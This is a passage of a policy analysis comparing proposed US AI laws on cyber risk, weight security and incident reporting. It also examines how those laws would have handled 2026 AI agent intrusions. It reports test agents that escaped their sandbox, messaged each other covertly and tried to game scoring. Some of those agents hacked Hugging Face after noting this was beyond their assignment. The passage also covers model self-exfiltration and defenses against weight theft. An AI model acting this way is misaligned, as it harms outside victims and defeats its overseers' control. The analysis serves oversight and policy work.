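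S.5616 would have treated Anthropic better by giving it a written explanation and a chance to appeal. But if the models were already on sale, as the word "suspend" implies, the under secretary would probably have been too late to open a review, so the bill might not have helped the government.

Signatories of the voluntary accord of September 2026 have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to a White House announcement reported in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The announced commitments don't give the auditor the power to stop a release.

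### The Senate talks

*US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported that in September 2026 three senators were considering a different kind of rule, a "duty of care" that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks.

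A duty of care applies to the developer's conduct, whereas a license applies to the model. A developer that learns of a jailbreak that unlocks its model's hacking skills and leaves it in place for a month has probably broken its duty of care, even if no criminal noticed. But a developer could meet that duty by taking every sensible precaution and still end up with a model that is too dangerous to release, so the senators needed a separate power to stop the release.

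The negotiators wanted a power to prohibit release but had not settled its form. Aides described a role for the federal courts if the government wanted to block a model, and a right for companies to challenge the decision there. It matters a great deal whether the government must win in court before it can stop a release or the company must sue after the government has stopped it, because in the second case the model stays off the market during the lawsuit.

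Reuters also reported that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, and to send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not determine what "reasonable" would mean. Government testing would have gone beyond S.5616, under which developers ran the tests themselves.

It was also unclear whether the legislation would cover cyber threats. Cruz wrote on X that it would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". He did not mention hacking, although, as Rozen noted, reports of AI agents hacking outside systems had intensified the concern behind the talks. Cruz may only have been giving examples. Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the committee Cruz chairs, wanted the national laboratories to test whether models could enable sophisticated cyberattacks as well.

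The negotiators were also considering a preemption clause, which would stop states from enforcing their own rules on certain risks from AI models. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups wrote to the Senate to oppose replacing strong state laws with weaker federal ones. They asked for mandatory independent audits and for the government to set binding safety standards itself, which a duty of care would not necessarily require. They also called for more examination of models before a company deploys them "both internally and externally". None of the three earlier proposals could have stopped a company from using a dangerous model internally.

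The talks had stalled by the end of the month. On 7 October, Cantwell published her own framework, with six principles for dealing with catastrophic risks and other AI harms, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). After the election, WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* quoted Cruz as hoping the two parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress.

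### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating its own draft bill among lawmakers. As CNA describes the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.

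Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine each large developer and its models. The developer could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the outcome, although a company could presumably look for a more lenient evaluator the next time. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in the District of Columbia to halt the model. No other federal agency or officer could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. This limit would prevent any other part of the government from repeating what happened in June, though neither CNA nor AFP reports that Anthropic wrote it for that reason.

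The framework requires a developer to satisfy the government before releasing a model. Anthropic's draft instead puts the burden on the government, which has to satisfy a judge before it can stop a model's release or use. Covering use makes the draft broader than S.5616 in one way, because the government could act on a jailbreak that criminals discovered a year after release.

The numbers set a severity threshold for cyberattacks, which S.5616 lacked. The theft of card numbers from one clothing shop would never reach it. Ransomware in a single hospital probably wouldn't either, but an attack on several hundred hospitals at once probably would. Between these cases, much depends on how a court adds up the losses. If 10,000 small firms each lose $100,000 to criminals who use the same model, the total is $1 billion, but no single attack comes close to the threshold.

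The wording on damage could also matter, because it is less precise for an attack on a payment network than for a bomb or a flood. The Cato Institute approves of the threshold as clear and largely objective, and quotes the draft's definition as covering "damage to or loss of property". But much of the cost of a cyberattack takes other forms, such as sales that a company loses while its systems are down, and lawyers would argue over whether stolen data is property.

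The "imminent" requirement may be the hardest to meet. A test can show that a model is able to break into a well-defended network, but not that someone is about to use it to do so, and no outsider has access to the model before release. Commerce would have to rely on predictions about attackers, and a cautious judge might want stronger evidence. Baker Botts observes that none of the incidents that leading AI companies had recently disclosed caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The draft requires risk rather than past harm, so a near miss could count, but the government would have few examples to show the judge.

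AFP reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill. The draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there was a strong federal law, so its position on the draft depends on whether this law would be strong enough.

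### Newer texts

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed more than this six weeks later. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes the outline he published on 30 November, which includes independent safety tests with government authority to block models deemed unsafe, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. S.5616 gave officials 90 days to review a model but did not require the developer to wait. Amodei's waiting period would also apply to a company's internal use, which S.5616 did not regulate.

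Several members of Congress have introduced or revised bills since October. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes one, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, from the Democratic senators Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim. Hashim and colleagues compare three others. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

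Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act brings back the license from the 2024 framework and requires approval before release. This is consistent with his office's complaint in August, since a license with published rules is easier to understand than an informal process that works like one. Independent organizations would do the testing. House Democrat Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent testers but contains no binding federal safety standards.

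The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two House Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three but think its timetable is too slow. The secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would take effect almost at once, but most other provisions would take effect only after 18 months. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete would grow about fourteenfold in that time.

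## What would be reported, and how model weights would be protected

An agency cannot block a model it doesn't know about. All three proposals would require companies to give the government information, but they differ on what companies must provide and when. None would require a developer to report a cyberattack carried out by someone using its model or by the model itself.

| Event or information | 2024 framework | S.5616 | S.2938 |
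|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a training run | Notice beforehand | No notice | No notice |
| Large purchase or rental of computing hardware | Seller or provider reports it | Report only if the customer or deal looks risky | No report |
| Large data center | No separate report | Owner reports name and location | No report |
| Safeguards | Possible reports | Reports on following federal standards | On request |
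| Weights, code and training data | No report | Possibly, during a review | On request |
| Cyberattack with or by the model | No report | No report | No report |
| Theft of the weights | No report | No report | No report |

### Notice before training

Under the framework, a developer would notify the oversight body before training a frontier model. Executive Order 14110 similarly required developers to inform the Commerce Department about their most advanced models.

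S.5616 drops this notice and requires a developer to announce a particular model only when it wants to release it. The sponsors may have thought the executive order was enough, since it was still in force when they introduced the bill, but President Trump revoked it a month later.

Two other duties would have partly filled the gap. Owners of covered data centers would have had to report their names and the centers' locations. Officials would have learned where the largest training runs could take place, but not who was renting the machines or what they were training. Developers would also have had to report on how they followed the red-teaming standards, which apply during training, and the Secretary of Commerce could have set the dates for those reports. Requiring the first report within a month of the start of training would have given the office something close to a notice that training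 had begun. Without such a deadline, a company could have trained a model in January, used it on its own premises until October, and told the office only when it wanted to sell access.

Early notice of a model would help with cyber risk because good tests, such as AISI's Zero Energy network, take months to build. An office that learned of a model only at the end of development would probably have to judge it by a test designed for earlier models.

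S.2938 also does not require companies to give notice before training, although it covers a company as soon as the company takes steps to begin a training run. The Energy Department would have to learn about the run some other way before it could ask the company for anything.

### Chip sellers and cloud providers

The framework would require companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing hardware for AI to report large purchases or heavy use. They would also have to vet their customers, especially foreign ones.

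S.5616 would have kept the vetting of customers but narrowed the reporting. Sellers of certain export-controlled chips and computers, and companies that rent out computing power over the internet, would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, internet address and ultimate owners, and find out where the customer would use the product. They would have had to report customers and transactions that might threaten national security. A very large order from a customer who raised no suspicion would not have required a report.

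The bill's definition of a cloud provider has no minimum size. It includes anyone who rents out processing, storage or networks on which customers can run software they choose. A foreign gang that rented one small server to send phishing emails would therefore have faced an identity check, unless the under secretary exempted small rentals. But the definition probably leaves out a developer that sells access to a finished model, because the customer only sends requests to it. The bill would therefore probably not have required an identity check if the same gang had asked a frontier model to write the emails.

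The checks would also have been easy to avoid. The bill treats anyone physically in the United States, and any company organized under US law, as a US person. A foreign intelligence service could have rented computers through a company registered in Delaware.

### Reports on safeguards

Developers covered by S.5616 would have reported how they carried out the federal standards for red-teaming and security. The under secretary would have had a year to set up the reporting procedures, which could have included ways to verify developers' claims about their security.

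The bill didn't specify how detailed these reports had to be, or whether developers had to file one per model or one per year. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examined the same problem in a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026, under which developers would publish reports on their safeguards. Khan considered these reports the part of OpenAI's plan that Congress could put into practice soonest, because developers already publish examples. But a working rule would have to settle what the reports contain, how often they are due, where developers file them, and who decides whether a developer has redacted too much. Under S.5616, developers would have sent the reports to the under secretary, so redaction would have been less of a problem, but the reports' contents and frequency would still have needed to be settled.

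Under the U.S. Senate text of S.2938, a developer would have to hand over only what the department asks for. This is weaker than the requirement described in the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), which has developers submitting product information before deployment. The department could ask for information including the model's code, training data and weights, and details of its architecture and training.

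In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), MIRI supports the bill and expects it to give the government the awareness it needs to keep up with AI. That would depend on officials asking developers for the right information. They might learn more about cyber risk from a list of the accounts a developer had closed for hacking than from the model's code.

### No duty to report an attack

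A model's developer often knows things about an attack that the victim doesn't. When ransomware locks a hospital's files, the hospital may never learn that a model wrote the code. The developer may have a record of the criminals' whole conversation with the model, including the jailbreak they used. If the developer told the government, officials could warn other developers to check whether the same jailbreak worked on their models.

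The framework requires reports on hardware, training and safeguards, but not reports of attacks. Under S.5616, a developer would have had to report its test results before release and its compliance with the standards, but not a later attack. The closest requirement is a cloud provider's duty to report risky foreign customers, but it would not have covered an attack by an American, or by an AI agent acting without anyone's instructions.

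S.2938 does have a term for such events, "adverse AI incident", but uses it only to direct the testing program.

The department might still be able to create a reporting duty. It can request information "necessary to carry out the program", and records of real attacks would help it estimate how likely attacks are. It could send every developer a standing request to report each new incident, and a developer that ignored the request would risk the bill's daily fine. The developer might reply that a demand for reports of all future incidents amounts to a regulation, which the bill gives the department no power to issue, and it is hard to predict who would win that dispute.

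The bill's definition would also make a poor trigger for reports, because it is broad enough to include every successful jailbreak. If a developer handled 500 million conversations a day and one in 100,000 involved a successful jailbreak, it would have to report 5,000 incidents every day, and officials would struggle to find the serious ones.

A narrower definition is possible but hard to write. Khan notes that four years after Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, a reportable incident still had no settled definition. For AI, a reasonable starting point would be any case in which a model enters, or helps someone enter, a computer system without permission. Drafters would then have to decide whether failed attempts count and how soon after discovering an incident a developer must report it. The late disclosure of some of the 2026 intrusions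 suggests that a deadline is needed.

### Why stolen weights are a cyber risk

Even a good reporting rule would fail if attackers had stolen the model, because they could run the weights on other machines, where the developer can't record or refuse requests or close accounts. RAND calls the weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work.

Theft would also undermine the power to prohibit release. If the under secretary banned a model because it was too good at hacking, foreign intelligence services would have a strong reason to steal it, since they could not buy access.

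### The order to CISA

S.5616 would have required CISA to "develop or identify" security standards for protecting weights and other sensitive information, in coordination with the NSA, NIST and the under secretary. Developers would have had to follow those standards. The framework includes a similar duty but doesn't name an agency to write the standards.

The word "identify" would have let CISA adopt existing standards. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) lists several candidates and recommends the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, or a rough equivalent, as a baseline for unreleased weights. CISA could have moved quickly by choosing one of these, but they are general information security standards and don't address the difficulty of protecting a model that thousands of machines have to use.

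The bill gave the under secretary a year to set up the reporting procedures but gave CISA no deadline, so developers might have had to report on standards that didn't exist yet.

CISA would also have needed an exception for open-weight models, since a developer can't safeguard weights that it has published. The framework avoids this problem by referring to models that leak "prematurely". S.5616 has no such qualification, even though it allows open release.

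### What a strong standard would contain

Most discussion of this subject uses a scale of five security levels from a 2024 RAND report. A developer at level 1 can keep out amateurs. Level 3 is meant to stop organized criminals and disloyal employees, and level 5 is meant to stop a foreign state that has made the developer a top target. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, estimated that most leading developers were between levels 2 and 3, but warned that no public information confirms this. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a web page from the company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, counts 38 distinct ways an attacker could get at the weights.

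In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) give a first draft of the requirements for level 5. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Security staff from leading AI developers and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA contributed to the work. The draft adds AI-specific rules to a large existing NIST catalog of security measures, so CISA could have used it without starting from scratch.

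Its central idea is the weight enclave, a small isolated network inside a single building. Every machine that handles the weights directly sits inside the enclave, and only software that the developer has tested and digitally signed can run there. Special hardware limits how fast data can leave. The limit works because weights are very large:

time needed to steal the weights = size of the weights ÷ rate at which data can leave

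A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes. A thief could copy it in about four and a half hours over an ordinary fast connection of 125 megabytes a second. If hardware enforced a limit of 100 kilobytes a second, whether or not anyone noticed the attack, the same theft would take about 231 days.

The limit conflicts with selling access to the model. If a million customers each received 200 bytes of text a second at once, the developer would have to send out 200 megabytes a second. At that rate, a thief who could disguise the weights as answers could steal them in less than three hours. The draft avoids this by forbidding any connection between the secure network and the outside world. This suits the draft's main case, a company that uses its best model for its own research, but it would rule out an ordinary commercial service.

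According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), developers that sell access to their models can limit and monitor outgoing data, check the identity of users with special privileges, and make sure that every message leaving the server matches an incoming request. The last measure would mean that a thief needs an outside accomplice to send the requests. The paper reports that Anthropic already limits outgoing data.

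Thiergart and colleagues propose that two authorized people approve any sensitive operation on the weights, and that companies vet and monitor staff more closely as their access increases. They are unsure whether a private company can vet its employees well enough without government help. S.5616 gave CISA no power to provide such help, for example by giving companies access to the government's security clearance system.

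The buildings and chips would take years. Rooms that hold the weights would have shielding against electronic eavesdropping, and the chips would encrypt any data that moved between them. Thiergart and colleagues, who aim to have level 5 ready for developers by 2028 or 2029, found that current commercial chips don't meet all of their requirements. Developers could not have met a CISA standard that required level 5 immediately, but a level 2 standard would have done little to stop a foreign state.

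CISA would therefore have needed several tiers, with stricter rules for more dangerous models, and would have needed to tighten the rules over time. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, expects AI models to make less well-funded attackers more capable, so a defense that stops criminals today may not stop them in a few years.

A model might also try to copy its own weights elsewhere. The draft treats this as a kind of insider threat and says many of the same defenses should work against it, but includes no measures designed specifically for this case.

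S.5616 also covered "other sensitive information", which probably includes the methods a developer uses to train its models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that better methods halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, two years of progress cuts the requirement to an eighth. A thief who stole those two years of methods could use about 1.25 × 10^25 operations to train a model as good as one that had needed 10^26, which is far below the threshold in all three proposals.

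Such methods are harder to protect than weights, because they exist in documents, conversations and researchers' memories. The strictest protections that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe include limits on researchers' travel and communication. S.5616 doesn't specify whether CISA could have required such limits.

### Weights in the government's hands

S.2938 would increase the risk of theft by letting the Energy Department collect model weights, because each copy is another target. If the department held the weights of all the leading developers (roughly five, according to Khan), a single break-in could expose all of them.

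The bill sets no rules for how the department should store the weights, who may use them or when it must delete them. It doesn't require the department to tell a developer if its weights are stolen. General federal rules on information security and trade secrets would still apply, and the department has long experience of guarding nuclear secrets. But the bill allows only 90 days to start the program, which is far too little time to build the kind of facility Thiergart and colleagues describe.

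The voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 handles this better than S.2938 does. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), makes the government's access to a model subject to "appropriate" protections for confidentiality and cybersecurity and against disloyal insiders. It doesn't spell out these protections, but a developer that finds them inadequate can refuse to take part. Under S.2938, a developer that refused would lose the right to release its model.

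A developer might still object that the department doesn't need the weights. The bill covers only material "necessary to carry out the program", and a red team can try to jailbreak a model through the same connection that customers use. Testing what a model can do without its safeguards requires more access, but the developer could provide a version that doesn't refuse requests and run it on the developer's own machines. The department's best reason for wanting the weights is secrecy, because running a classified test on a company's computers would reveal the questions to the company. Congress could resolve this by requiring the department to test models on the developer's premises whenever possible, and to meet the same security standard as the developer whenever it takes a copy.

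## How the 2026 agent intrusions would have fared under each text

In the best-documented AI intrusion of 2026, a model that OpenAI was testing internally broke into another company's systems. Better protection for model weights would not have prevented this, because nobody stole the model. The strongest controls in all three proposals apply to a model's release, so they are poorly suited to preventing attacks by unreleased models.

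### Three intrusions

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. On 8 July the agents got past the controls and onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of the production systems at Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers store and share AI models and data. They downloaded four private code repositories and reached a limited amount of internal data.

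A research prototype did most of this. Only a few employees used it, and OpenAI never meant to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, played a smaller part and ran with fewer safeguards than the commercial version.

Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that studies AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored. Many had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made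 up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Some agents attacked Hugging Face even after noting in their reasoning that doing so was outside their assignment.

The Australian case, from June 2026, is much less well documented. The target was a government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) covers it in half a sentence, as part of a list. That list also includes attempted hacks of the US Department of Commerce, which would have housed the new office proposed in S.5616. The firm doesn't name the model or say whether the agents were in training, under test or working for a customer.

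In the third case, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organizations during cybersecurity tests, Anadolu Agency reported. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one internal model.

### Whether the models were covered

If Congress had passed either bill on the day it was introduced, its main parts could have been running by July 2026. The deadlines for S.5616's standards and for starting S.2938's testing program would both have been in December 2025.

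Coverage would then have depended on training compute, which is uncertain for every model in these cases. OpenAI describes its prototype as "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol, but that phrase doesn't give a number of operations, and "scale" could refer to parameters instead. If Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is right, a successor would have needed only about one and a half times that model's compute to pass the threshold. Both OpenAI models may well have passed it, but outsiders can't check. The same is true of the Claude models, and in the Medicare case there isn't even a model name.

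S.5616 also might not have covered the OpenAI prototype at all, because it applies only to models that users in the United States can access, and OpenAI never planned to offer the prototype to the public. The government would have had to argue that OpenAI's own researchers were "users". If that argument failed, even the parts of the bill unrelated to release would not apply to the prototype. A company could then train a model of any size and keep it for its own research with no obligations to the new office.

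S.2938 has a similar weak point, because it covers only developers of systems "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". OpenAI could have argued that a research prototype is not for use in commerce. That defense seems weaker than the one under S.5616, because OpenAI would still be a covered developer if GPT-5.6 Sol was above the threshold, and the Energy Department could then have asked about its other large systems. The 2024 framework has neither condition, so it would have covered the prototype on compute and general ability alone.

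### Inside the developer's custody

OpenAI did not deploy its prototype under either bill's definition, which requires the developer to give access outside its custody. OpenAI had not given anyone outside the company access to the model, and nobody there had chosen to let the agents out. It arguably lost custody when the agents reached the internet, but only their actions, not the model itself, reached Hugging Face. A power to prohibit deployment therefore would not have applied, and neither would S.2938's ban on release by developers who don't take part in its program.

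Even a ban on GPT-5.6 Sol under S.5616 would have made no difference, because OpenAI could have kept testing the model internally. A ban might have given it more reason to do so, since a developer seeking a re-review would want new evidence about the model's hacking ability. The federal evaluation in S.5616 could also have called for a test much like the one that went wrong.

The custody rule could also restrict outside testers. If a developer lets an independent evaluator use an unreleased model over the internet, it gives access outside its custody, which on a literal reading is deployment. Under S.5616 the developer would have to complete the federal evaluation before giving that access. The METR team avoided the question by working on OpenAI's premises, but many evaluators work remotely, and a bill meant to encourage scrutiny shouldn't make their work harder.

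S.5616's standards for developing and training covered models apply whether or not a model is released. They would have best suited the early part of the Hugging Face incident, because the agents first learned to leave one another messages during training runs in May. Testing an already trained prototype less clearly counts as development, though a regulator would probably say that it does. S.2938's duty to take part in testing doesn't depend on release either.

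The table assumes that Congress had enacted each text, including the framework, in time.

| Case | Text | Was the model covered? | Did a duty apply before release? | Could the government have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face; Anthropic's tests | 2024 framework | Yes, if above 10^26 | Notice before training | No power over internal tests |
| Hugging Face; Anthropic's tests | S.5616 | Models with outside users, if above 10^26; internal models probably not | Training-stage standards, for covered models | Only by asking a court to enforce a standard |
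| Hugging Face; Anthropic's tests | S.2938 | Probably, if above 10^26 | Taking part in federal testing | No |
| Medicare portal | 2024 framework | Unknown | Notice before training, if covered | By refusing a license, if the model was on release |
| Medicare portal | S.5616 | Unknown | Training-stage standards and an evaluation, if covered | By an earlier ban, if the model was on release |
| Medicare portal | S.2938 | Unknown | Taking part in federal testing, if covered | No |

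The Medicare rows differ because a customer may have been running those agents. If so, the model was outside the developer's custody, and a license or a review before release would at least have given officials a chance to hold it back.

### What the duties might have achieved

The court order in the table is a narrow remedy. At the Attorney General's request, a judge could have ordered a company to follow a containment standard under S.5616, and perhaps to halt a test until it did, but could not have made the company give up the model. Someone in government would also have had to know about the test before the Attorney General could seek an order.

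There would also have been no time to act once the attack began. The agents went from running code on one Hugging Face server to having administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours, and OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, a week after it ended. Any useful rule would have had to work inside OpenAI before the attack.

It had several occasions to do so. In late May an OpenAI team saw agents using the improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, responders traced it to ExploitGym, and the staff on call advised that the test didn't have to stop. On 5 July the company found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. It shut the service down, repaired it and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet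 the next day. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the signals.

A standard under S.5616 could have required developers to stop any run in which an agent got past its network limits, and keep it stopped until someone senior had reviewed the case. That might well have prevented the attack, because the leaders who handled the July incident did not know how much the agents were communicating. But nothing in the bill suggests that its sponsors had containment in mind, and an under secretary who shared their focus on misuse might not have written a standard on networks.

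S.2938 is closer in subject to the event but gives the government less power. Its testers might have found the agents' tendency to cheat on hard tasks if they had known about the prototype and asked for it in time. They could then have told OpenAI, but the company would not have had to act on their advice.

S.2938 would have helped after the intrusions. METR could investigate because OpenAI invited it, but OpenAI set the scope and kept the right to remove non-public information. METR judged that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report notes, and the company gave it more than a thousand full transcripts. Another company might share less. Under the bill, the Energy Department could demand such records under threat of a fine, as long as it needed them for its program.

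### How the argument in Congress changed

Hawley and Blumenthal's letter of September 2026 supported S.2938 by citing a threat that the bill's text never names, but the Hugging Face attack would easily count as an "adverse AI incident" under the bill, since the agents broke their operators' rules and went beyond their assigned scope. The letter is weaker on the remedy, because an attack of this kind is a reason to want rules sooner than the bill's evidence-gathering program could supply them.

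Other senators used the incident to promote quite different bills. Mark Warner cited the attack when he introduced his AI AGENT Act on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its role, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The bill does not seem to be a response to hacking. Its full title refers to access, gatekeepers and "nondiscriminatory transfer", and Warner had already published a draft in June.

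A July bill from Jerry Moran, one of the sponsors of the 2024 texts, would add the incident-reporting duty that those texts lack. According to PYMNTS, it would require reports to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering certain dangerous incidents, including attempts by a model to evade human oversight or bypass safeguards. If the seven days had started when OpenAI's team noticed the unauthorized internet access in late May, the department would have learned of it in early June, more than a month before the attack. OpenAI might have argued that it had not yet "discovered" anything dangerous, because the people who saw the activity did not understand what it meant.

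On 30 September Hawley chaired a Senate hearing on attacks by AI agents. METR's president, Chris Painter, told the senators that agents often work too fast and do too much for people to supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to watch other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). He asked for more public information about incidents and about how well safeguards work. Several senators supported him, but the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

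Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds (Republican, South Dakota) wrote letters about cyber defense, which deserves attention whatever Congress decides about developers. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests, and none of the three proposals would help a company in that position secure its own systems. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon, and some of those will belong to people beyond the reach of any American rule on testing.

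### Liability for hacking by agents

Hawley also wanted to make companies pay for the damage. On 1 October he and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which builds on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. That law forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and lets victims who have lost at least $5,000 sue. Dickinson Wright explains that the word "intentionally" makes it difficult to sue a company over a break-in it knew nothing about, because intent is hard to show.

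The new bill has separate tests for people who run an agent and those who build it, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

- An operator is liable for knowingly running an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss.
- A developer is liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

A developer could face civil and criminal liability, and Murphy spoke of prison for the heads of AI companies. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop operators and developers from committing or attempting hacking offenses.

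MeriTalk's wording of the operator test is awkward because recklessness normally means that a person knew of a risk and ignored it, and it is hard to say what it would mean for an agent to be reckless. Hawley's own description is easier to apply. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes an op-ed in which he would make users liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". Under that wording, a court would consider what the operator knew.

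OpenAI was both the operator and the developer in the Hugging Face case, and it certainly ran the agents knowingly. A prosecutor would call it reckless to resume the tests two days after finding a serious compromise, while the company would point to the repairs it had made and to the isolated environment. On the developer test, OpenAI could hardly deny having reason to know that its models could hack, since it was measuring that ability. The dispute would be over whether the safeguards were reasonable. A jury might find that they weren't, given the earlier warnings, but this is far from certain, because outside experts often accept that testing a model's full ability requires switching some safeguards off.

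Neither test, as described, depends on training compute or release, so the bill could cover an internal prototype, a small open-weight model that a company runs as an agent, or whatever attacked the Medicare portal, provided American law applied. In that respect it is broader than any of the three earlier proposals. If an attorney general learned of a dangerous test in progress, a suit to block the company could stop it.

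The drawback is that most of this happens after the damage. A threat of prison may make executives more careful, but it doesn't specify what they should do, and a hospital that loses its records to an agent needs them back sooner than a court can rule. Some victims might never be paid in full. *Panel* (Keith, 2026) reports that experts at a Congressional Internet Caucus panel discussed compulsory insurance for catastrophic AI risks, modeled on nuclear accident law. They also warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent did something unlawful.

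Liability can also discourage openness. METR wrote that it had weighed the risk of deterring companies from inviting outside investigators. That risk grows if an investigator's report can become evidence in a criminal trial. A developer might also avoid testing for hacking skills so that it doesn't know about them. The words "had reason to know" reduce this temptation but don't remove it.

Here Hawley's two bills could support each other. The test under S.2938 has no pass mark, but it would still have a consequence, because a developer that had received the Energy Department's report on its model's hacking ability could not later claim ignorance.

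Two lawsuits against OpenAI, described by Dickinson Wright, are already testing existing law. A nonprofit sued under California's computer fraud and unfair competition laws, and Florida's attorney general sued both the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In the nonprofit's case, OpenAI has pointed to its technical report, its slower development and its decision to hold back a model. On 7 October a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue AI developers (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

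### The case against new rules

President Trump considers existing powers adequate and argues that new restrictions could hold back American technology. Speaker Johnson had already signaled that the House would not act before the election. Several Republicans at Hawley's hearing were more worried about China. Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged the fears about AI but said the country must keep innovating and not fall behind.

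RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), an opinion piece in a conservative outlet, opposes the liability bill on principle. It argues that the people who commit a crime should answer for it, and that punishing developers for hacking is like punishing a carmaker because robbers used its car to get away. This is a fair point about misuse, including the article's own example of Chinese hackers who impersonated administration officials, since they can be blamed without a new theory of liability. The argument works badly for the Hugging Face intrusion because no criminal was misusing the agent. OpenAI built it and set it running, and it left its test environment with no person directing it.

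The libertarian magazine Reason objected to S.2938 before any of these intrusions, in *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). It quoted Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, who called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". That is an overstatement, because the bill lets a cooperative developer release a model that tested badly. Reason also complained that testing takes time and money that companies could use to stay ahead. This complaint is more practical and harder to dismiss, but poor containment also causes delays. After the attack, OpenAI delayed its largest training runs, and on 25 July it stopped all work on the prototype and the models derived from it.

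The best evidence for a voluntary approach is how OpenAI behaved once it understood what had happened. It told Hugging Face the same day, went public the next day and published a long account of its own mistakes, though no federal law on frontier AI required this. But Hugging Face had already announced the break-in on 16 July and was investigating it, so OpenAI's role might have come out anyway. It is impossible to know what OpenAI would have done if Hugging Face had not noticed the break-in.

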